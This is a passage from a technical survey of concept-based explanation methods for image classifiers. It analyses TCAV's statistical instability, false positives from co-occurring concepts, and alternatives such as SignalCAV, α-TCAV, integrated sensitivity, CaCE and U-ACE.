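where $\mu$ is the true sensitivity, $\sigma$ is the noise from a single example, and $N$ now counts all the examples behind the vector. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability of a positive sign is

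$$p = P(S_N > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The vote is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. For a neutral concept, $\mu = 0$, so $p = 1/2$ and the variance is $1/4$ for any number of examples $N$. This is the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. More examples bring the sensitivity closer to zero, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

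For a whole class, the result depends on how often the images' sensitivities have the same sign. Each image counts as 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. If the errors in two images' sensitivities have a correlation of $\rho$, the covariance of their counts is $\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. With many images, the variance of the class score approaches the average of this covariance over all pairs. The covariance is 0 for independent errors, 0.083 for a correlation of 0.5, and $1/4$ for a correlation of 1. Aslam and colleagues proved that all images have the same sensitivity in the last layer before the logits, so their signs always agree there.

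Averaging over $s$ separately learned vectors divides the variance by $s$, to $1/(4s)$ for a neutral concept. With ten vectors, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. A neutral concept would then score at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 about a third of the time.

In practice, the plateau is sometimes small. In the curves Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to their results, the TCAV score's standard deviation levelled off at about 0.04 or less for three texture concepts and the class "zebra" in ResNet-50. For the concepts "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts income, it levelled off at 0.23 to 0.31 with a support vector machine. Borderline images may not fully explain those higher values, because the fitted variance of the vectors also levelled off well above zero. When Wenkmann and Garreau subtracted average activations instead of training a classifier, the vectors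 became more stable and the scores' standard deviation levelled off at about 0.14 in one layer and 0.02 in another.

### When every run uses the same concept images

The figure of $1/(4s)$ is for vectors that each have their own concept images. In the usual procedure, from Kim and colleagues, only the reference images change between runs, so the error due to the concept images is the same in every run and averaging can't remove it.

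Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of a vector learned by subtracting averages. With $n_1$ reference images and $n_2$ concept images, it is

$$\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe the spread of the two sets of activations. A million reference images would remove the first term and leave the second unchanged.

For a neutral concept, the sensitivity of an image in run $j$ is $c + r_j$, where $c$ is the error from the concept images and $r_j$ is the error from that run's reference images. Over many runs, the share of positive signs approaches $\Phi(c/\sigma_r)$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of $r_j$. If the two sets of images are equally large and equally varied, $c/\sigma_r$ has a standard normal distribution, so the share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a layer where all images have the same sign in each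 run, the average of 500 runs is therefore as likely to be near 0.05 or 0.95 as near 0.5. Testing those 500 scores against 0.5 at the 5% level would give a significant result for the neutral concept about nine times out of ten.

### A tiny effect with a score near 1

With enough examples, the same formula gives a nearly certain answer even for a concept with a tiny effect. Suppose the true sensitivity $\mu$ is $0.01\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the single-example noise.

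| Examples | $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$ | Expected TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 3.16 | 0.999 |

The model and the effect are the same in every row. The score of 0.999 is correct in that moving towards the concept does raise the output, but the increase may be too small to ever change a prediction. Shared concepts often have such small effects. In Yang and Kim's scene model, for example, the pasted objects slightly lowered the confidence in most pictures. A large enough sample will give such an effect an extreme and highly significant score.

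### What the significance tests rule out

Researchers use several tests to filter out meaningless concept scores.

| Comparison | What a significant result rules out | How an unused concept can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against 0.5 | the sign is equally often positive and negative across runs | the same concept images bias every run, or there is a tiny real effect |
| Scores against those of random vectors | a typical arbitrary direction would score the same | the concept's vectors agree on a sign, however small the sensitivity |
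| Concept classifier against one trained on permuted labels | the layer contains no readable trace of the concept | the layer encodes the concept but the model doesn't use it |

Comparing a concept's scores with those of random vectors accounts for the network's geometry, which comparing them with a fixed 0.5 does not. But in the last layer, random vectors score 0 about half the time and 1 otherwise. If a concept's vectors all score 1, the difference is statistically significant even when the sensitivity is only 0.0001.

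For the permutation test, Schrouff and colleagues resample the pictures 100 times. Each time, they train ten concept classifiers with the labels "concept" and "reference" shuffled. They accept the concept if fewer than 5% of the shuffled classifiers do as well as the real one. Colour in the orientation model passes easily because the real classifier makes no mistakes. The scores can also be compared with those from the shuffled-label vectors. Colour was significant in two layers by this comparison, even after a correction for testing several layers and concepts. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities instead of the TCAV scores would be a stricter test.

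A recent medical example shows how little TCAV scores can depend on what a model has learned. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a control classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real pattern to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the actual melanoma classifiers. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical value for those classifiers, or 89% with Captum's version of TCAV. Of all the Captum scores, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1.

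Two methods that measure the size of a change seemed to do much better, but Rahman and colleagues point out that this was mostly because the control's outputs were small. One method edited the images with a generative model, and the other used a regression on concept values. For both, the control's largest effect was only 2% to 3% of the typical value. These figures rose to 47% and 45% when the researchers divided each model's effects by the standard deviation of its logits. They also ran TCAV on only one classifier with shuffled labels, so the comparison is imprecise.

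They trained 17 more such classifiers to test the image edits, and again found statistically significant responses. However, the size of the effect relative to the variation in the logits separated these models from classifiers trained to recognise a particular concept. TCAV also missed some concepts that a model needed. Rahman and colleagues required the right concept to have the highest average score and to differ significantly from random vectors in at least six of eight settings, and TCAV met this standard for 11 of 16 classifiers.

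### Learning a steadier vector

One way to reduce the noise is to learn the vector differently. The boundary of a support vector machine depends mainly on the few examples closest to it, so it can shift when the reference images change. Aslam and colleagues replaced it with SignalCAV, which measures how strongly each activation varies together with the concept label $t$:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2 n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar a)(t_i - \bar t)$$

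Here $a_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, the bars mark averages, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. If $t$ is 1 for concept images and 0 for reference images, this is exactly the difference between the two average activations. Every example contributes to an average, so replacing a few of them has little effect. (Such vectors also resist unrelated signals in the activations, which matters for co-occurring concepts.)

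Aslam and colleagues learned 30 vectors per concept and found that the scores varied less with SignalCAV in 11 of 13 combinations of a model and a dataset. The standard deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.12 for skin lesions in the Inception-v3 network, and from 0.13 to 0.05 for ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50. In the other two combinations, which used synthetic images of geometric shapes, it rose by at most 0.011. For the concept "necktie" in a classifier of hair colour, the support vector machine gave scores of 0.52 ± 0.40 and 0.45 ± 0.34 in two late layers of DenseNet-121, and neither was significant. With SignalCAV, all 30 vectors gave a score of 1 in both layers.

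However, a steady score can still be wrong, as the score for colour was in the second layer of the orientation model. Aslam and colleagues count lower p-values as an improvement, but a lower p-value for a neutral concept makes a false positive more likely. They did not test a concept that an intervention had shown to be neutral. For "necktie", they relied on the fact that 99.35% of the blond people in the photographs don't wear one, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the model uses neckties.

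Aslam and colleagues also found scores that were almost perfectly repeatable within each layer but nearly opposite between two adjacent layers. On the face photographs in DenseNet-121, the average standard deviation with SignalCAV was just 0.003, yet scores in the final average-pooling layer and the layer directly before it differed by 0.8 on average. On ImageNet, the support vector machine usually gave better agreement between layers in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and they recommend it for complex tasks like this one.

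### Replacing the vote with a probability

α-TCAV keeps the idea of a vote but makes it depend on how far the sensitivity is from zero, compared with its uncertainty. Let $S_i$ be the sensitivity of image $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be its standard deviation over repeated draws of the pictures behind the concept vector. For a class with $m$ images, Schnoor and colleagues define the score as

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

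An image whose gradient is zero counts as 0.5. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote changes with the gradient, and very large values give ordinary TCAV.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. A sensitivity three standard deviations above zero counts as 0.999, and one a tenth of a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.54. The other value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, gives the same expected score as averaging over $s$ vectors, but needs only one vector, learned from all the examples. With $s = 10$, $\kappa$ is $1/3$, and the same two sensitivities count as 0.84 and 0.51.

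The next table compares the results for a neutral concept, again assuming that all images vote alike.

| Score | Possible values | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV with one vector | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| TCAV averaged over ten vectors | 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1/3$ | mostly near 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.13 |

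The last row has about a third less variance than the average over ten vectors. But more examples don't reduce any of these variances, because $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ both approach zero and their ratio varies as much as before. With $\kappa = 1$, a neutral concept can easily score 0.9 instead of 0.5, as one should expect from a probability based on data that carry no evidence either way.

Neither setting measures importance. For the effect of $0.01\sigma$ with 100,000 examples, the expected score is still 0.987 with $\kappa = 1$. To make the score reflect effect size, one has to use $\Phi(\alpha S_i)$ with a constant $\alpha$ that doesn't grow with the number of examples. A neutral concept's score then settles at 0.5, and with $\alpha = 1/\sigma$ the tiny effect scores about 0.504. But someone has to choose $\alpha$, and so decide how large an effect must be to matter.

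Schnoor and colleagues tested the two recommended settings on the CUB bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 examples per vector. They relearned each vector 250 times and compared the results with an average over five vectors. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with the setting that imitates averaging, which gave nearly the same mean scores as real averaging. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so on these photographs α-TCAV mainly affected how certain the scores looked.

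These experiments don't show whether the scores were correct, because Schnoor and colleagues compared them with a reference vector learned from more pictures, not with interventions on the images. They checked individual votes only on images whose reference sensitivity was clearly different from zero, which leaves out the neutral cases. They also built a second reference vector that weighted each species equally, and the two references often gave different counts of the images in a class with positive sensitivities. They acknowledge that smoothing cannot correct a vector that partly represents the species instead of the attribute.

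The theory bears on a practical disagreement about how to use a fixed number of pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting them into several modest runs and averaging the scores, while Schnoor and colleagues prefer to put them all into one vector. With 1,000 pictures and a true effect of $0.1\sigma$, one vector gives an expected TCAV score of 0.999, but ten vectors with 100 pictures each give only 0.84, because each vector is noisier. Splitting and averaging therefore reduces the variance but also pulls the score towards 0.5. This helps a method pass a shared-concept test for the wrong reason, since the score of a concept that the model needs also moves towards 0.5.

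### Measuring the size of the effect

Integrated conceptual sensitivity, or integrated sensitivity for short, drops the vote altogether. It compares the activations $a = f_l(x)$ of an image with baseline activations $a'$:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = (a - a') \cdot v_C \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + u(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, du$$

The factor before the integral is how far the activations have moved in the concept's direction. The integral is the average sensitivity along the path, which accounts for saturation. A steep gradient might raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92. Schrouff and colleagues use the class's probability as the output and average the result over the images, so a small effect produces a small score.

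A special case shows why the sign of a small error stops mattering. For the last layer of a two-class model, with the nearest completely undecided activations as the baseline, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2\theta \,(p - 0.5)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the concept vector and the model's weights, and $p$ is the predicted probability. In the example with the learned vector (0.01, 1), the cosine is about 0.01, so the score can be at most 0.00005. Changing the vector to (−0.01, 1) leaves it the same, while TCAV jumps from 1 to 0.

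On the coloured bars, integrated sensitivity gave colour a score close to 0 in the orientation model. Orientation scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. In the six comparisons where TCAV's contrasts had mostly ranged from 0 to 1, integrated sensitivity with a black image as the baseline gave median contrasts between 0.33 and 0.56, and none of the ranges included 0. Results on BAM were similar in the last layer of ResNet50. The scene model needs the concept "bedroom" and the object model doesn't, but TCAV's median contrast for it was 0 (range 0 to 0.07). Integrated sensitivity gave a median contrast of 0.90 (range 0.87 to 0.92).

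The choice of baseline is the main difficulty. A baseline should contain no information, but the orientation model gave a plain white image a 100% probability of showing a vertical bar. It also classified random noise with high confidence, sometimes as vertical and sometimes as horizontal. If the white image is the baseline, the model's output for a real vertical bar is no higher than its output for the baseline, so there is no overall change to attribute to the concepts.

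The baseline that subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the concept vector avoids this. But a small $\lambda$ makes every concept look unimportant, and a large one can make every direction look important. Schrouff and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$ for BAM and left how to choose it to later work. The altered activations may also not correspond to any realistic picture with the concept removed. For some images, Schrouff and colleagues found a visually identical picture for which the concept classifier's output was reversed but the model's prediction stayed the same.

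### Basketball, and the danger of a false pass

In EfficientNet-B3, an ordinary ImageNet model, TCAV scored the concepts "ball", "hoop", "jersey" and "floor" at 1 each for the class "basketball". It also scored perceived gender at 0.85 and perceived race at 0.91, which would alarm someone checking for discrimination. Integrated sensitivity ranked the ball highest, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and jersey. Its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on permuted labels.

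It isn't known whether the model uses race, because nobody changed the players' appearance while leaving the rest of the picture as it was. Schrouff and colleagues say that the result doesn't prove the model unbiased. The concept classifier for race was only about 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the objects. A poor vector lowers integrated sensitivity because the score depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the model's weights, so a vector 60 degrees away keeps only a quarter of the score. The low score for race could therefore mean that the model doesn't use race, or that the vector represents it badly.

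The risk is greatest when the layer is wide and there are few examples. Many directions can then separate the concept images from the reference images, and most of them are nearly perpendicular to the one the model uses. In large networks, Schrouff and colleagues sometimes obtained scores below 0.1% of the probability scale. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images increased the contrast in most layers when they subtracted the concept vector, but helped only marginally when they used a black image as the baseline. Trying different kinds of regularisation to penalise large weights in the concept classifier did not raise the scores.

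A shared concept would pass the test in such a layer even if the method couldn't detect anything there. The model contrast score helps to identify this problem if the tester uses the same layer and number of examples in both models. For "dog" in an early layer of ResNet50, the median contrast was 0, so a low score in that layer of the scene model isn't evidence for or against the method.

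## High scores from co-occurring concepts

Even a stable concept vector gives a misleading score if it represents more than the concept it is named after. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of street photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. A classifier could recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so editing out the cars would leave its output unchanged. But most of the example pictures used to create a concept vector for "car" would also contain a bicycle, so the vector would point partly towards "bicycle", and "car" would get a high score for the class "bicycle".

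A co-occurring concept can get a high score in three situations:

| Situation | Changing only the concept in the image | High score |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the concept itself | changes the output | correct |
| The model uses only a companion, which accompanies the concept in the training data | has no effect | false positive |
| The concept images differ from the reference images in something else that the model uses | has no effect | false positive |

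Better example pictures will remove a false positive if the concept and its companion appear together only in the examples. If they also appear together in the training data, the network may represent them in similar directions.

A concept that is equally common in every class can still get a high score if its example pictures also contain another concept that the classifier uses. For example, a user might collect dog pictures taken mostly in parks and reference pictures taken mostly indoors. The resulting vector represents "outdoors" as well as "dog", and a scene classifier surely uses "outdoors".

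### The causal concept effect

To tell these situations apart, one has to change the concept and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues turned this into a score, the causal concept effect. For a concept $C$, images $I$ and a model output $f$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone makes the concept present while everything else about the image stays the same. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that happen not to:

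$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0]$$

Suppose that 90% of horizontal bars are red, 90% of vertical bars are green, and a model recognises orientation perfectly without using colour. Its average output for "horizontal" is then 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green ones, a difference of 0.8. Recolouring a bar doesn't change the model's output, so the causal concept effect of colour is 0.

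Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with this split. The network learned not to use colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. They also varied the split and repeated the experiment with an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers. The percentages in the table are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red, or of bathrooms and showers that contain the object.

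| Images | Share with the concept | Causal concept effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

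The table only partly supports Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that TCAV overestimates the concept throughout. A TCAV score of 1 means that the concept raises the output for every image, even if only slightly, so it is compatible with an effect of 0.58. The clear false positives are the 60–40 bars and the 90–10 bars, where recolouring had no effect. The object in the 60–40 bathrooms raised the model's output by 13 percentage points on average, so a score above 0.5 was correct.

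Surprisingly, the networks also ignored colour at 90–10, but they relied on it heavily at 98–2. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues had to choose bathrooms and showers, which are easy to confuse, because classifiers trained on more distinct scenes ignored the object. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the concept.

### How a companion gets into the vector

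Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class fooled TCAV. A short calculation shows how this could happen if the example pictures had the same 90–10 split as the training data. Let $r$ be the change in the activations when a bar turns from green to red, and $h$ the change when it turns from vertical to horizontal. If the two changes simply add up, the difference between the average red picture and the average green one is

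$$v = r + (0.9 - 0.1)h = r + 0.8h$$

The model's output does not depend on colour, so moving along $r$ does not change it. The sensitivity to $v$ is therefore 0.8 times the sensitivity to "horizontal". If "horizontal" raises the output for every picture, the sensitivity to $v$ is always positive and the TCAV score is 1.

In general, the factor in front of $h$ is the companion's share among the concept images minus its share among the reference images. If the companion appears in 60% of the concept images and 40% of the reference images, the factor is 0.2, which would still give a TCAV score of 1 if the vector contained no noise. More example images would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. A score that measures size would shrink with the factor, but would reach 0 only when the two shares are equal.

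Alternatively, colour may have had a real influence on the logit that was too small to change the model's answers. The sign count would turn that into a score of 1 as well.

With equal numbers of red and green bars in each class, the factor is 0 and colour should be neutral. Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV scored the importance of colour "as zero" in this case. Schrouff and colleagues, using similar bars, found colour significant in two of three layers. These results may conflict less than they seem to. "Zero" presumably means that colour had no significant effect, since a TCAV score of 0 would be an extreme result. The networks also differed, and given the instability that Schnoor and colleagues describe for unused concepts, one analysis can easily find no effect where another finds a strong one. A single favourable result on balanced bars is therefore weak evidence that TCAV handles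 unused concepts correctly.

### Red triangles

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept vector entangled if it represents another concept as well as its own. By their formal definition, a "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if every image with a triangle lies further along the "red" vector than every image without one. In practice, they measure the cosine similarity of the two concepts' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example with the bars, $r + 0.8h$ has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with $h$, assuming $r$ and $h$ are the same length and at right angles.

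To study entanglement, they built Elements, a collection of computer-generated images with four objects each. They can set the colour, shape, texture, size and position of every object, and each class is a combination of properties, such as "striped triangles". They trained networks on three versions:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | all combinations are equally common | no positive similarity |
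| E2 | only triangles can be red | small and positive |
| E3 | all triangles are red, and nothing else is | almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in E1. In E2, "red" also scored high. Yet the E2 network recognised all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, including those where the triangle was blue or green. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use "red".

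This shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still influence its output. Only triangles are red in the test images too, so a network that treated red as additional evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes. Recolouring a blue striped triangle red and measuring the change in the output would settle the question. The edited image would still be of a kind that the network saw in training.

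The example pictures probably contributed to the high score. Nicolson and colleagues' examples for "red" contain four red objects, with shapes that occur in the dataset. In E2, these are all triangles, whereas the reference images contain a random mixture of shapes. The vector would therefore represent "triangle" to some extent even if the network kept colour and shape separate. A tester could use red circles and squares as examples instead, but the E2 network was not trained on any, so its activations for them may be unusual. In E3, no selection of the available images can separate the two concepts, because the examples for "red" are also examples for "triangle".

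Concepts that exclude each other can also affect each other's vectors. In Elements, the vectors for "red", "green" and "blue" pointed partly away from one another, so moving towards "red" also meant moving away from "blue". A low score for "red" could therefore mean that the class depends on blue. The effect was weaker in a version with six colours, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that natural photographs often have such neat groups of alternatives.

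### When the example pictures differ in more than the concept

Co-occurring concepts are harder to notice in photographs. For an ImageNet classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures show a hedge next to a path or road, which explains the similarity to "hedge".

The choice of reference images matters just as much. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and learned vectors for clinical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". With random skin pictures as references, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. With pictures that experts had labelled as having no such structures, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts tended to be the most similar. The vector for "regular vascular structures"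 had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for its opposite and no similarity above zero with that of any other concept.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the opposite concepts share the same reference images. That would make sense, since images of regular and irregular structures both differ from the references in having structures at all. A vector learned this way may largely represent "has vascular structures". To isolate regularity, one would have to use images of irregular structures as the references.

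The problem was not apparent from the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, they were similar with either set of references, and irregular structures raised the score for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores.

A concept can also co-occur with a position in the image. The vector for "dark borders", black areas along the edge of a picture, depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the concept classifier more accurate, but the vector still depended unevenly on position. To find such cases, Nicolson and colleagues plot the length of the vector's component at each position in the layer. They also recommend learning vectors in several layers and checking that the vectors for related concepts are as similar as expected. This can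 expose a bad vector, but low similarity to the concepts tested doesn't rule out co-occurrence with an untested one.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) showed that explanations of the same model can change drastically with the photographs used to produce them. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) measured this for a scene classifier, using two photo collections, ADE20K and PASCAL. The researchers ranked 730 concepts for each of 50 scenes and divided each rank by 730, so that importance ran from about 0 to 1. For TCAV, switching collections changed the importance of the salient concepts by 0.41 on average.

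It also changed by 0.41 for a linear surrogate that predicted the model's logits from human labels of the concepts. That surrogate uses no concept vectors, so bad vectors can't explain the change. Instead, the two collections differ in how often concepts occur and which ones occur together. An auditor should therefore use images like those the model will process, and repeat the analysis with another set of images.

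### Classifier directions and differences of averages

Even with suitable examples, the concept vector depends on the method used to learn it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual method, training a linear classifier, with subtracting the average reference activations from the average concept activations. A classifier is trained to separate the two sets, and the direction that best separates them may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

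The noise-cancelling example shows the difference. One unit contains the signal plus the brightness, $x_1 = s + d$, the other contains only the brightness, $x_2 = d$, and the model outputs $x_1 - x_2$. Suppose there are two dark reference pictures and two bright concept pictures, with the signal equally often positive and negative in each set:

| Picture | Signal $s$ | Brightness $d$ | Activations |
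|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Dark | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Bright | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Bright | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The second unit separates bright from dark pictures perfectly, but the signal makes the first unit unreliable, so a support vector machine returns the direction (0, 1). The average activations are (0, 0) for the dark pictures and (1, 1) for the bright ones. Their difference, (1, 1), is the direction in which brightness moves the activations.

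The classifier therefore produces the misleading vector from the original example, with a sensitivity of −1 for every picture and a TCAV score of 0. The difference of averages has the correct, neutral sensitivity of 0, but TCAV's formula would also give it a score of 0.

Pahde and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with these model weights and this concept direction. They rotated the direction of an unrelated disturbance and relearned the vectors. The sensitivity stayed at 0 when they used the difference of averages, but varied with the disturbance's direction when they used the classifier, even though the model and the concept stayed the same.

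They then tested real networks on images to which they could add a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. For each image, the true direction is the activations with the concept minus the activations without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was, even though the classifier was better at telling the two sets of images apart. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept classifier's vector is correct.

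The direction also mattered when they used the vectors to stop a model from relying on the timestamp, by training it further with a penalty on its sensitivity to that concept. VGG16's accuracy on pictures with a timestamp was 28% without the penalty. It rose to 69% when the vector came from the difference of averages, and to at most 37% when it came from any of four classifiers. In a vision transformer, a different type of network, accuracy was 73% with the difference of averages and up to 72% with the classifiers.

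Their evidence for TCAV on real networks concerns only concepts that the model needs. They generated ten classes of bird, each defined by a single body part. With the difference of averages, the score for the defining part was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks they compared. In one of those networks, this was also true with every classifier. A method that gave every concept an extreme score would do equally well, so this experiment provides little evidence about false positives.

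### When the concepts are correlated in the images

The difference of averages gave the right answer for brightness because the signal was balanced. Suppose instead that $s$ is 1 in three quarters of the bright pictures and in one quarter of the dark ones. The average activations are then (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0), and their difference is (2, 1). The sensitivity is 2 − 1 = 1 for every picture, which gives a TCAV score of 1. The support vector machine still returns (0, 1) and a score of 0, so the first score is too high and the second is too low.

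When concepts are correlated, the classifier can give a better vector than the difference of averages. Take a layer in which one unit represents colour (1 for red, −1 for green) with some random noise, and the other represents orientation (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical). The split is again 90–10, and the model uses only the orientation unit. The table gives the vector for "red" from a least-squares classifier and from the difference of averages, scaled so that the colour part is 1. The orientation part then equals the sensitivity, and should be 0.

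| Standard deviation of the noise in the colour unit | Classifier | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| 0.3 | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.8) |
| 0.6 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) |
| 1 | (1, 2.2) | (1, 0.8) |

If the layer represents colour cleanly, the classifier gives orientation no weight. As the noise grows, orientation becomes a better clue to the colour than the colour unit, and the classifier relies on it increasingly. The classifier is therefore especially prone to including companions when the concept is hard to read from the activations. The difference of averages always includes the companion in proportion to the imbalance. TCAV would still give a score of 1 in every case except the top one for the classifier, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivity.

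Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show this weakness in real photographs in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They used differences of averages to learn vectors for the attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Attributes that often appear together, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", had very similar vectors. So did "beard" and "necktie", which both occur mostly in pictures of men.

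### Surrogates with many concepts

A linear surrogate predicts the model's output from all the concept values at once. It can assign the effect to the co-occurring concept "horizontal" and give "red" a weight of 0 if "horizontal" is on the concept list and the concept values are accurate. Otherwise, the weights can be badly wrong.

Piratla and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. They gave three surrogate methods only four concepts, each of which applies to one colour from each class:

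| Method | Weight of "red or blue" | Weight of "blue or red" | Weight of "blue or green" | Weight of "green or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-CBM | −75.4 | 21.9 | −23.1 | −1.4 |
| O-CBM | −1.8 | −1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| U-ACE | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y-CBM and O-CBM are versions of existing methods, and U-ACE is Piratla and colleagues' own method. Weights from different methods aren't on a common scale, but within Y-CBM, "red or blue" and "blue or red" have very different weights with opposite signs, although they mean the same thing.

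Such weights can arise when the measured concept values contain a trace of something useful. Let $u$ be what the model uses, $v$ something irrelevant, and let the values of two concepts be $c_1 = 0.01u + 0.99v$ and $c_2 = 0.02u + 0.98v$. Then

$$-98c_1 + 99c_2 = u$$

so the surrogate predicts the model perfectly with two enormous weights, although each concept is at least 98% irrelevant. This is noise cancelling again, now inside the explanation.

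The four colour concepts are somewhat more informative than Piratla and colleagues assume. Exactly one of "red or blue" and "green or blue" applies to a red or green image, while both apply to a blue image and neither applies to a white one. Together, these two concepts determine the class, much like the left and right shoes. A linear surrogate can't represent this combination, so 0 is the right weight within the surrogate but doesn't show that the concepts are irrelevant to the network.

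U-ACE, short for Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations, avoids the large weights by estimating how reliable each concept value is. The user describes a concept in words, and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, measures how well each picture fits the description. U-ACE then checks how well the classifier's own activations can reproduce these values. A poor fit gives the concept a wide margin of error, and the surrogate penalises weights on concepts with wide margins. In a simplified case, Piratla and colleagues derive the weight of concept $k$ as approximately

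$$\frac{u_k \cdot w}{\lVert u_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \sigma_k^2}$$

where $u_k$ is the concept's average vector, $w$ the model's weights, $\sigma_k$ the uncertainty of the vector and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

To check that U-ACE follows a known cause, Piratla and colleagues pasted the letter U or Z into the corner of photographs of cars and planes. They trained one model with U on all the cars and Z on all the planes, one with both letters equally common in each class, and one with the first arrangement reversed. The importance of U for "car" should go from positive to negative across the three models. It decreased as expected with U-ACE and with the methods they compared it to, including TCAV, so the experiment doesn't favour U-ACE. It also doesn't show whether the letter was neutral in the balanced model, because they compared ranks, which have no neutral value.

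When up to 50 irrelevant animal names were added to twelve relevant concepts (ten for cars and planes, plus the two letters), U-ACE continued to rank the relevant concepts highly, while O-CBM and Y-CBM did worse with every addition. The theory predicts this because each added concept is another chance for noise to produce a large weight. If each irrelevant concept has a 2.3% chance of outscoring the only relevant one, the relevant concept has a 79% chance of ranking first against 10 irrelevant concepts, but only a 31% chance against 50.

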